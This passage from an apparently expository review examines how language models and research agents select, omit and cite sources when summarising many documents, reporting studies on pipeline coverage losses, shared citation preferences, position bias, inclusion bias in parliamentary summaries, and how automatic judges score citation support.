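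In the table, Codex classified 84 of the 102 articles as discussing the weather pattern in substance but cited only 27, so it left out many it had classified as substantial. Claude Code classified 52 as substantial and cited 79. Classifying and citing were separate tasks, so a tool might have judged the articles differently the second time. Even so, the gap for Codex suggests that limited space or choices made during writing reduced its coverage.

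### Losses along the pipeline

Small losses at successive stages compound. Suppose a system that writes surveys in stages receives 100 papers. It assigns 90% of them to at least one section and cites 75% of those assigned. Of the cited papers, 95% get a valid marker, and 95% of those remain after editing. The final source coverage is 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 61%, although no stage loses more than a quarter of the papers it receives. Each rate must be a share of the papers left after the previous stage, or the multiplication counts some losses twice.

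Losing a constant percentage of papers at each stage lowers coverage, but doesn't make it fall as N grows. With 400 papers and the same four rates, coverage would still be 61%. It falls only if at least one stage loses a larger share of papers as N grows, for example because it has a fixed capacity. The table assumes that the sections have room for at most 200 distinct papers in total.

| Stage | Left from 100 papers | Left from 400 papers |
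|---|---|---|
| Assigned to a section | 90 | 200 |
| Cited in the draft | 68 | 150 |
| Given a valid marker | 64 | 143 |
| Kept after editing | 61 (61%) | 135 (34%) |

The two columns differ only in the assignment stage. A researcher who looked only at the finished surveys would see coverage fall from 61% to 34% and might blame the writing model. Recording the papers at every stage avoids this mistake.

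Huang and colleagues published enough data to follow part of this process in real agents. All seven models had the same copy of Wikipedia, search tools and limits on their actions. The table gives averages over 144 questions.

| Model | Pages retrieved | Open requests | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 74.3 | 30.0 | 18.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 119.5 | 27.9 | 19.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 67.2 | 27.7 | 17.8 |
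| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.4 | 17.4 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 63.4 | 24.2 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.4 | 9.3 | 7.8 |

Most of the reduction occurred between retrieving a page and opening it. There were 13 to 26 citations per 100 retrieved pages, but 51 to 84 per 100 open requests. GLM 5.2 retrieved 45 more pages than Qwen3.8 Max but made only 1.4 more citations. These ratios only approximate source coverage, because an agent may open a page twice or cite it several times. Each model also determined how much it retrieved, so the table doesn't show what one system would do with more pages.

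Searching more widely doesn't solve the problem by itself. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) compares agents that search repeatedly with systems that use simpler retrieval. The agents' main advantage was in avoiding irrelevant evidence and connecting the rest to the report. They gained less from finding more relevant evidence.

The search for research papers can miss more of them than all the later stages combined lose. *TaxoBench* (2026) reports that the best of seven deep research agents found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited, and that the best of three current agents tested later found 25.1%. If the four later stages kept 61% of the papers found by that last agent, the finished survey would cite about 15% of the experts' papers, although source coverage would still be 61%.

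Some of this loss comes from restricted access. When Al Kalbani and colleagues had Codex search for the 102 weather articles, it found 42 without a university library login and 82 with one. Claude Code found 15 without a login and 79 with one. The models and instructions were the same in both conditions.

### Limits, choices and errors

If a summary of 120 papers has a 500-word limit and doesn't have to include every study, it is reasonable to leave most of the papers uncited and to cite just one for a finding that several of them report.

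In any task, it is an error to overlook a relevant paper because of the text around it or to lose a citation because its title is garbled. Fixing the number of papers per section is a design decision that saves space and lowers cost, but it can cause errors by excluding a paper before any model has assessed the paper's relevance.

A larger context window would mainly help where coverage is lost because input space is limited. AutoSurvey's excerpts come to about 90,000 tokens per subsection, and a larger window could hold more papers or longer excerpts. It would also help a small model like the one in Chaganti's test.

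A larger context window wouldn't remove a word limit or make repeated findings distinct. It wouldn't necessarily improve the use of evidence either. Levy and colleagues kept prompt length constant, and most models still did worse with more documents. GPT-4o mini also scored lower on citations when it received full papers instead of abstracts.

A larger context window can lower source coverage if users fill it with more papers but keep the same output limit. If a 500-word summary has room to cite at most 24 papers, it can cover up to 60% of a set of 40. If the user supplies 400 papers because the larger window can hold them, maximum coverage falls to 6%.

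## Which sources are left out?

Two summaries can have the same source coverage and leave out very different papers. If a model cites 10 of 30 papers roughly at random, the omissions vary, and someone who reads several summaries will eventually come across every paper. If it omits the same papers every time, reading more summaries won't reveal them. A researcher can't tell which is happening from one summary and needs many summaries of overlapping sets of papers.

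### A test with 120 papers

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad and colleagues ran such a test on 120 real papers about knowledge distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded famous and obscure work. The models received the real title and abstract, an invented author surname and a random year, but no citation count or venue. They therefore couldn't favour a paper for its visible prestige, though they might still have recognised one from its abstract.

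Each of 120 prompts contained 30 of the papers, drawn at random and listed in random order. Half the prompts asked for a short review and half for a position piece, with at most ten citations. Each paper appeared in about 30 prompts, and eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received the same prompts. Because every prompt contained the same number of papers, the experiment shows which papers a model omits but not how omission grows with the number of papers provided.

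The researchers compared each model's citations with a random baseline. For every summary, a program picked papers at random from the same 30, choosing as many as the model had cited, and repeated this 150 times. If a model had cited ten papers, each of the 30 had a one-in-three chance of being picked each time.

The comparison needs a baseline because random selection also produces uneven citation counts. If every paper were cited equally, any twelve papers, a tenth of the collection, would get 10% of the citations. Under random selection, the twelve most cited papers get 15.6%, because by chance some papers appear in more prompts or are drawn more often.

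| Model | Citations going to the top tenth of papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
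| Random baseline | 15.6% | 0 |

Every model concentrated its citations well beyond the baseline. The number of papers a model never cited ranged from 2 to 20, and chance can't plausibly explain even the lowest count. If a model cited ten of 30 papers at random each time, the probability of it missing a given paper 30 times in a row would be (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000.

The models also tended to omit the same papers. For each model, the researchers calculated how far each paper's citation rate was above or below the baseline. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for chance variation. Models from different companies agreed nearly as well (0.63 to 0.70) as models from the same company (0.77 to 0.83).

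This agreement limits what a reader gains from asking several models. When all eleven received the same prompt, about six of its 30 papers (19%) were cited by none of them. If the models had chosen papers independently at random, that figure would be about 1%. Asking one model again doesn't help much either. Two runs of GPT-5 mini on the same prompt shared about seven of their ten citations, whereas two random selections would share three or four.

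### Why scarcity exposes a preference

In the pilot without a citation limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and the researchers could not distinguish the models' choices from random selection. The cap on how often each paper can be cited explains much of the difference. If each paper appears in 30 prompts, a model can cite it at most 30 times, so the twelve papers in the top tenth can collect at most 360 citations. With ten citations per summary, the 120 summaries contain 1,200 citations, and the top tenth can receive up to 30% of them. With 25 per summary, the total is 3,000 and the maximum falls to 12%, barely above an equal share of 10%.

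A model may therefore have the same preferences in both conditions. With room for 25 papers, it cites the papers it favours and most of the others, but with room for only ten, each favoured paper it cites takes the place of another.

Several models came close to the 30% maximum, and Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly exceeded it, which is possible because some papers appeared in more than 30 prompts. These models must therefore have cited their preferred papers in most of the prompts that included them.

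A limit of ten citations from 30 papers is strict, and the experiment didn't test anything between that and no limit, so it doesn't show how much preference matters when a summary can cite half of its sources.

### Are the models choosing the more relevant papers?

A shared preference could be good judgment. The prompts asked about "Knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning", and some of the 120 papers are closer to that topic than others. The models tended to cite *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features* and not to cite a paper on detecting objects in 3D. More generally, they cited papers more often when the title and abstract used core terms such as "teacher" and "student", and less often when they used terms from applications such as speech or video. The correlation between this keyword measure and how often a paper was cited was 0.54. A human author limited to ten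 citations might well make similar choices.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave the task to eight experts in the field, who together completed 53 of the 120 prompts. The experts worked with the same papers, the same disguised details and the same limit as the models. Because the experts only had to select papers, while the models had written whole texts, the researchers also reran the models with instructions to return only a list.

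| Selector, on the same 53 prompts | Citations going to the top tenth | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven models, writing a text | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |
| Eleven models, selecting only | 22.9–34.5% | 6–53 |
| Experts, selecting only | 18.9% | 2 |
| Random baseline for the experts | 18.7% | 1.6 |

The experts' choices matched the random baseline, which is higher than before because each paper appeared only about 13 times, leaving more to chance. Their lists overlapped with the models' lists no more than chance would produce. The experts therefore didn't arrive at the models' preference from the same abstracts, and the difference doesn't come from the models having had to write prose.

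The comparison is weaker evidence about experts in general, because one person completed 41 of the 53 prompts. That person's choices also matched the baseline, so the result isn't just from averaging eight experts with different preferences. But an expert's selections can look random if the expert considered most of the papers equally suitable, took a different angle on each prompt, or chose without much thought. Nobody assessed whether the experts' selections would have made better reviews.

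The experts may also have had a weak preference that 53 prompts were too few to detect. The researchers estimate that, measured by variance, it could be at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's. In percentage points, the experts' underlying citation rates could still differ between papers by roughly a quarter as much as the models' did.

Relevance may still explain part of the models' behaviour, since they favoured papers on core methods. But it doesn't explain why a model never cited a paper across 30 different sets of competing papers, when the experts saw no reason to exclude it. All the papers came from one subfield of machine learning, and nobody has repeated the test on, for example, clinical trials, where the studies in a review have already been screened for relevance.

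Further experiments, mostly with GPT-5 mini, traced the preference to the meaning of the abstracts. When other models reworded all the titles and abstracts, GPT-5 mini favoured nearly the same papers as before. When the researchers paired each title and abstract with a different surname and year, the text kept its high or low citation rate. The invented surnames and years accounted for only about 5% of the variation in citation rates between papers. Most of that effect came from the surname, although a random surname carries no information about the research.

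The researchers couldn't determine where the preference comes from. The models may have learned from their training data which ideas people usually cite, or they may associate similar kinds of writing with important papers. Hiding authors and citation counts doesn't remove the preference, and neither does switching between models from different companies. Dividing the prompts evenly among all eleven models removed only 28% of the excess overlap between reference lists, and the best mixture the researchers found still left 55%.

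### When model-written papers join the pool

Alemohammad and colleagues also tested what happens when models cite from a literature that increasingly consists of their own writing. After each round of 120 prompts, the model's 120 texts joined the pool for the next round. Each prompt still contained 30 documents drawn at random. By the last round, the pool held 1,440 documents, including the 120 original papers. The researchers tested eight OpenAI and Google models but excluded the Claude models because they kept exceeding the ten-citation limit.

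| Average per prompt | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Real papers among the 30 documents | 30 | 2.4 |
| Chance that the model cites a real paper it receives | 33% | 63% |
| Citations to real papers | 9.87 | 1.53 |
| Real papers' share of all citations | 100% | 15.6% |

The models became more likely to cite any given real paper, but real papers received far fewer citations in total. An unchanged preference can explain both trends. If a model tends to favour real papers, each one is more likely to get one of the ten places when the prompt contains fewer other real papers. Under random selection, its chance would have stayed near 32%.

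Comparisons within single rounds support this explanation. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, each additional real paper in a prompt lowered another real paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points. The effect had the same direction in all eight models, but in two it was small enough to be due to chance.

Competition may not account for the whole rise from 33% to 63%. In the second round, when half the pool was real, the models cited real and generated papers at almost the same rate. Later generated papers also received fewer citations than early ones, perhaps because they were worse. In real literature searches, a frequently cited paper becomes easier to find, but in this experiment a citation never changed a paper's chance of appearing in the next prompt.

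### Position in the prompt

A model may also omit a paper because of its position in the list. Shuffling the papers separates this effect from a preference for certain content. Suppose a model cites paper A 60% of the time when it is in the first half of the list and 40% of the time when it is in the second half. For paper B, the rates are 30% and 10%. Over many random orders, each paper appears equally often in both halves, so the average rates are 50% for A and 20% for B. The 20-point advantage of an early position raises both averages equally and so doesn't affect the 30-point gap between them.

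In the citation experiment, the researchers shuffled the papers in every prompt, so position can't explain why the models kept favouring the same ones. Changing only the order accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's citation rates between papers. With four times as many prompts, the share due to order fell to 0.4%, while the share due to the text rose from 89% to 93%.

The 1.5% figure is what remains after averaging over about 30 orders, so it doesn't measure how strongly position affects a single summary. A user who asks for one summary supplies the papers in only one order, so the effects of position don't cancel out.

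In *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), a GPT-5.4 agent answering everyday questions cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a search result and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. This difference may be due to the pages' content rather than their position, because search engines try to put the best pages first.

The researchers selected 113 pairs of pages to isolate the effect of position. Both pages in a pair came from the same search and supported the same fact. The researchers replayed the agent's research with only the order of the two pages changed and had it write a new answer. Moving a page above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points. In a separate check on other data, the effect was zero. The original gap of 42.3 points therefore clearly exaggerates the effect of order, but subtracting 7.9 from it wouldn't give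 the exact contribution of page quality, because the pairs weren't a random sample of all the pages.

In another experiment, researchers at the software company Sprinklr gave six models pairs of nearly identical product reviews with invented brand names and recorded which review each answer cited first (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026, *What Gets Cited*). When only the order differed, the models almost always chose the review at the top. In their other tests, the researchers used both orders of each pair to cancel this advantage, and the models still favoured reviews that were on topic, stated a price or had a recent date.

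The number of sources cited per answer probably explains part of the contrast between these two studies. About 86% of the answers about products linked to only one page, so they could include only one of two equivalent reviews, and the order could determine which. GPT-5.4 cited a median of six documents per answer, so it could often include both documents in a pair. In a summary of research papers, position may therefore matter most when several papers report the same finding and the summary cites only one.

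A low rank doesn't exclude a source. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) reports that, in data from ChatGPT's web search, two model versions cited 24% and 19% of the pages ranked below fifteenth. These are observed rates, so they combine the effects of a page's rank and its content.

Position also affects whether a model finds a fact. Models often make less use of material in the middle of a long prompt than at either end, a pattern called "lost in the middle". In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They moved that document to five different places and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst. In English, the gap was 6.8 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. With 500 questions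 per language, two points is about ten questions, so part of these smaller gaps may be chance. The gaps were larger in some other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. The study also tested finding one answer, which is a different task from deciding which of 20 relevant papers to cite.

Tests that shuffle the order of sources before summarising them give mixed results. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed, and was summarised in all six possible orders. The summaries were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 points on a similarity measure, with no difference between the second and third articles. Measures of shared wording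 and factual consistency showed no significant effect. Ma prompted the model to represent all three articles fairly and didn't count citations, so the small shift in similarity doesn't mean that the model left an article out.

Older systems also varied in how much the order of their sources affected them. Shuffling the source documents made no significant difference to summary quality in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022), except on one news dataset whose documents were already partly sorted by relevance. *Mixture of Knowledge Minigraph Agents for Literature Review Generation* (2024) reports that the order of the papers changed the order in which a generated literature review introduced its concepts. According to *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023), a different order could reverse the reported conclusion of a systematic review.

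The position and content of a passage in a long document can both affect whether a summary omits it. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) tested eight small open-weight models on legal opinions and on 40 computer-graphics papers. The summaries drew mostly on the beginning and end of each document. In the legal opinions, the models covered the conclusions better than the reasons behind them, even when the researchers controlled for position. In the papers, the models tended to leave out claims about earlier research. Their summaries of the papers omitted 34 to 50% of the key facts and misstated at most 1.3%.

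### Inclusion bias in parliamentary debates

A debate is a useful comparison with a set of papers because each speech is a separate source and a fair summary should say who argued what. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) used 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches, or about 25 per debate. Five models each summarised every debate by four methods, once from the original languages and once from the official English translation, producing 2,000 summaries.

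The researchers distinguish inclusion bias, where a summary systematically omits what certain speakers said, from hallucination bias, where it misrepresents them. To measure both, they gave another model only the finished summary and asked it to reconstruct each speaker's contribution. They then scored how closely each reconstruction matched the original speech. A speaker left out of the summary scored zero. Three people checked a sample of 30 reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate.

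The table shows the scores that the study's regression predicts for the start, middle and end of a debate, calculated here from the study's published coefficients. In the one-step method, the model summarises all the speeches together. In the staged method, it summarises each speech separately, combines these summaries by type of content, such as arguments or proposals, and then writes the final text.

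| Model | One step: start / middle / end | Staged: start / middle / end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

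With the one-step method, the Claude models represented the opening speakers much better than the rest. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the closing speakers and ignored many of those in the middle. GPT-5 had the smallest relative differences. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't reduce the effect of speaking order in any of them. The staged method did reduce it, but partly by representing the opening speakers less well. With Claude Haiku 4.5, representation of the opening speakers fell by more than representation of the middle speakers rose.

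The researchers kept the speeches in their original order, so some of the differences may reflect content. For example, an opening speaker who introduces the proposal may deserve more space. But all five models summarised the same debates, and some favoured the start while others favoured the end, so the importance of the opening speeches can't explain all the differences.

The Claude models also represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, even when working from the official English translation. Their summaries represented speakers from left-of-centre parties better than those speakers' opponents, mainly because they included more of what the left-of-centre speakers had said. The summaries did not distort the opponents' views more.

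Phi-4 showed a similar advantage for left-of-centre parties only with the staged method. Its one-step summaries left out so many speakers because of when they spoke that the researchers couldn't detect any difference between the parties.

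## Do the cited studies support the claims attached to them?

Estimates of how often citations fail to support their claims vary widely. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, had AI systems answer questions from research papers and found that about 3% to 18% of the citations lacked support. For research agents on the open web, *Cited but Not Verified* reports failure rates of 23% to 61% among the leading models. The tasks differ, which may explain part of the gap. But Goo and colleagues got both ends of their range from the same answers by changing only the automatic judge that checked them. A support rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how support was defined and which judge was used.

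### Citation recall and precision

Many studies use or adapt the definitions from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Let s be a statement and C the set of sources it cites. The function φ(text, s) equals 1 if the text establishes s and 0 if it doesn't.

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all sources in C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

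precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and source c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

A source c is irrelevant if it doesn't establish the statement s alone and the other sources in C establish s without it, that is, if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(all sources in C except c, s) = 1. A text's citation recall is the average over its statements, and its citation precision is the average over its citations.

Suppose a summary cites three papers for the sentence "The drug lowered blood pressure and did not raise the risk of falls." Paper 4 is a trial that measured blood pressure, paper 9 is a study of falls, and paper 12 reports how many adults have high blood pressure.

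| Source | Establishes the sentence alone? | Do the other two establish it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 4 | No | No | 1 |
| Paper 9 | No | No | 1 |
| Paper 12 | No | Yes | 0 |

Papers 4 and 9 together support the whole sentence, so recall is 1. Precision is 2/3. If the summary cited only papers 4 and 12, recall and the precision of both citations would be 0, even though paper 4 supports half of the sentence.

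If two cited trials each establish the whole sentence, both citations count as precise. Gao and colleagues allow this because people also cite redundant sources to strengthen a claim. But if paper 4 established the whole sentence and paper 9 established only the part about falls, the citation to paper 9 would count as irrelevant.

Other measures, including DeepTRACE's citation accuracy, score each statement-source pair separately. Under that rule, none of the three citations in the table would pass, although the papers together fully support the sentence.

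High scores on both ALCE measures don't guarantee a useful summary. A system can score almost perfectly by copying the top search result and citing it, but the summary would then cover only one source. The benchmark therefore also scores fluency and the correctness of the answer.

### How automatic judges decide

Gao and colleagues computed φ with an 11-billion-parameter entailment model. Its outputs matched human labels 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision.

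Most newer studies give a general language model the claim and the source text and ask it to judge whether the source supports the facts in the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a citation to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it does not support the claim because it defines them as infinite sums.

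Goo and colleagues compared five judges on 208 scientific claims, each paired with a passage that people had labelled as supporting the claim or not.

| Judge | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% |

They then ran the judges on answers that four open-weight models had written from research papers. The most lenient judge, AttrScore, labeled about 3% of citations unsupported when the models used a plain prompt. The strictest, DeBERTa, labeled 14 to 18% unsupported, depending on the system.

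Goo and colleagues attribute much of this rise to strict judges rejecting sound citations. The error rates in the table fit that explanation only loosely. In the table, DeBERTa rejects about 75% of supported claims, yet it rejected at most 18% of all the citations in the systems' answers. The test claims must have been harder to judge than the systems' own sentences, so the table can't be used to correct the rates.

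The judges also disagreed about which citations were faulty. When three of them checked 300 cited sentences, they mostly agreed about which citations had support, but another judge approved 60 to 80% of the citations that one judge flagged. Two judges could therefore report the same error rate but flag different sentences.

Mistaken citations in real summaries may be especially hard to detect because the cited paper is usually on the right topic. Goo and colleagues set a threshold on AttrScore's ratings that caught 90% of unsupported citations when the wrong passage came from elsewhere in the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of the scientific claims that people had labelled unsupported.

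Leung and colleagues tested eight newer judges on a long report that cited web pages and covered 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes. They had planted errors in about 60% of the claims. Six AI models proposed labels for the 624 pairs of claim and source, and a human reviewer checked them all. Even when the planted errors were subtlest, the judges rejected about 86% or more of the claims. Their more common mistake was rejecting citations that did support the claim. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of these, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%.

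Errors of this size can change a headline figure considerably. If 80% of a report's citations were supported and a judge correctly rejected the other 20%, those two rejection rates would lower the score to 65% and 42%. The rates come from one deliberately misleading report, so they may be lower for an ordinary one.

Other tests found closer agreement with people. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini's classifications of citation failures with the majority view of three annotators. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95% of claims and with another on 80 to 90%. People differ in how strictly they read a source, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

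Older judges tended to make the opposite mistake, accepting claims that the sources didn't support. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined examples from seven datasets, with the claim supported in half of them. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 wrongly accepted claims in 32.8% of the examples from a dataset of expert questions. Only half of those examples lacked support, so it accepted about two-thirds of the unsupported claims. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached only about 80% on a score that weights supported and unsupported claims equally.

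The researchers examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5. About two-thirds came from missing a detail or failing to draw a simple inference. Another 27% arose because the annotators had seen a whole web page while the model had received only an extract. Newer models should make fewer detail and inference errors, but a judge that receives only an abstract will still miss evidence in the body of the paper.

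### Web reports and search depth

In *Cited but Not Verified*, researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers had 14 models answer research questions as agents with web search. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. An AI judge assessed relevance and support. The table shows results for six of the models.

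| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave working links in at least 94% of cases and linked to relevant pages in at least 80%, but the pages supported the claims in 39 to 77%. So a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. All of these models are older than the current ones.

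The method probably makes support look somewhat worse than it is. The judge assessed each source separately, so a sentence that needed two sources could fail against both. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to the preceding uncited sentences, even if it was only for the last one. For the relevance check, the researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters, and the factual check may have used the same shortened text. Goo and colleagues found that checking only the start of a source makes the unsupported rate several times higher. The researchers calibrated the factual judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions but don't report how often it was wrong.

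They also tested two models with different limits on tool calls, the actions an agent takes to search or read. The table gives the share of citations that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

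The paper describes the result as a drop of about 42%, but the drop is 42 percentage points. Average accuracy fell from 79.3% to 37.3%, a relative decline of 53%. The models differed widely, with GPT-5.4 losing 62 points and Claude Opus 4.6 losing 22. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 21 between 100 and 150.

The researchers attribute the decline to information overload. The experiment can't establish this because it varied the maximum number of calls, not the number of sources. An agent with more calls may also write a longer report, make more specific claims or attach more citations to each sentence. Any of these could lower the score even if the model used each source equally well. The paper doesn't report how many citations the reports contained or how long they were at each limit, so it's also hard to tell how much of the sudden drops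 is due to chance.

Experiments that directly varied the number of documents found smaller changes. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 either 5 or 20 Wikipedia passages per question. With 20, citation recall rose from 68.5% to 73.0%, and precision from 75.6% to 76.5%. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, asked five models to list the points on a subtopic in sets of 2 to 10 synthetic news articles or conversations. The share of incorrect points changed by at most about five percentage points for most models and rose by up to ten for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both experiments used older models and small sets of short documents, none of them research papers. They show that support doesn't have to fall as documents are added, but they don't rule out a decline with 50 or 100 papers.

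### Partial support

A yes-or-no verdict must count a source that supports most of a sentence as supporting either all of it or none of it. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) instead asked annotators to rate the citations for each statement from 1 to 5. The statements came from answers that four models wrote from Wikipedia and web passages. About 62% of the ratings were 5, 10% were 1, and 28% were in between.

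An entailment-based recall score correlated with these ratings at only 0.41. The researchers' own automatic score reached 0.73, but it had an advantage because they designed it around the same principles as the annotators' instructions.

Their score also depends on the passages that the model received but didn't cite. A citation that supports half of a claim is more useful if no better source was available. A source can support a claim and still be a poor choice. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about inertia cites the script of a science-fiction film, although a physics book would be more credible. A research summary would have a similar problem if it cited a passing mention of a result when the original trial was in the input set.

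Some sentences don't need a source. Annotators judged that 13% of the statements restated the question, followed from earlier sentences or drew on information from the model's training. Citation recall counts these sentences as failures if they have no citation.

In the clinical test described earlier, Zhang and colleagues asked models to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Most of the shortfall came from claims that were only partially supported. The table gives the results for all fourteen models. Its last column also counts claims for which a judge found the missing evidence elsewhere in the guideline sections that the model had received.

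| Model | Claim coverage | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
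| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 92.1% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 66.1% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Eleven models had claim coverage above 90%, but the share of claims that their quotations fully supported ranged from 33% to 78%.

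The models together produced 7,049 claims with at least one verbatim quotation. The quotations fully supported 55% of these claims and partly supported 43%. In fewer than 2% of cases, they gave no support or contradicted the claim. Counting partial support would raise the share of supported claims from 55% to 98%.

Of the faulty claims, 87% added a detail that the quotation lacked. Long sentences were more likely to do this, and the two larger Claude models wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4. But both also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length, so length doesn't explain the whole gap. The judge's verdicts are fairly reliable here. On 70 cases, the judge's kappa with two human annotators, who both co-wrote the paper, was 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.85 between the annotators.

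A summary that cites whole papers is closer to the last column, because a reader can look beyond a single quotation. But that wider search won't always find support. In the answers Goo and colleagues examined, most of the truly faulty citations had no supporting passage anywhere in the supplied material. One answer cited a passage for the claim that unsupervised fine-tuning might need further training to work best, but the passage only compared fine-tuning with another method.

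### Did the claim come from the cited source?

Even when a cited source fully supports a claim, the model may not have used that source to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model cites a source for a claim it wrote from memory. The paper defines a citation as faithful if the source was in the input, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

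A citation can be correct even if the cited document had no effect on the answer. For example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" and cite a document that says so. The model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

To test for this kind of word matching, the researchers had Cohere's Command R+ answer questions from five short Wikipedia passages and cite them. They took a phrase the model had cited, typically two to four tokens long, and added it to a different document without any factual context. They then ran the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document for that phrase.

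| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One that the model had considered relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

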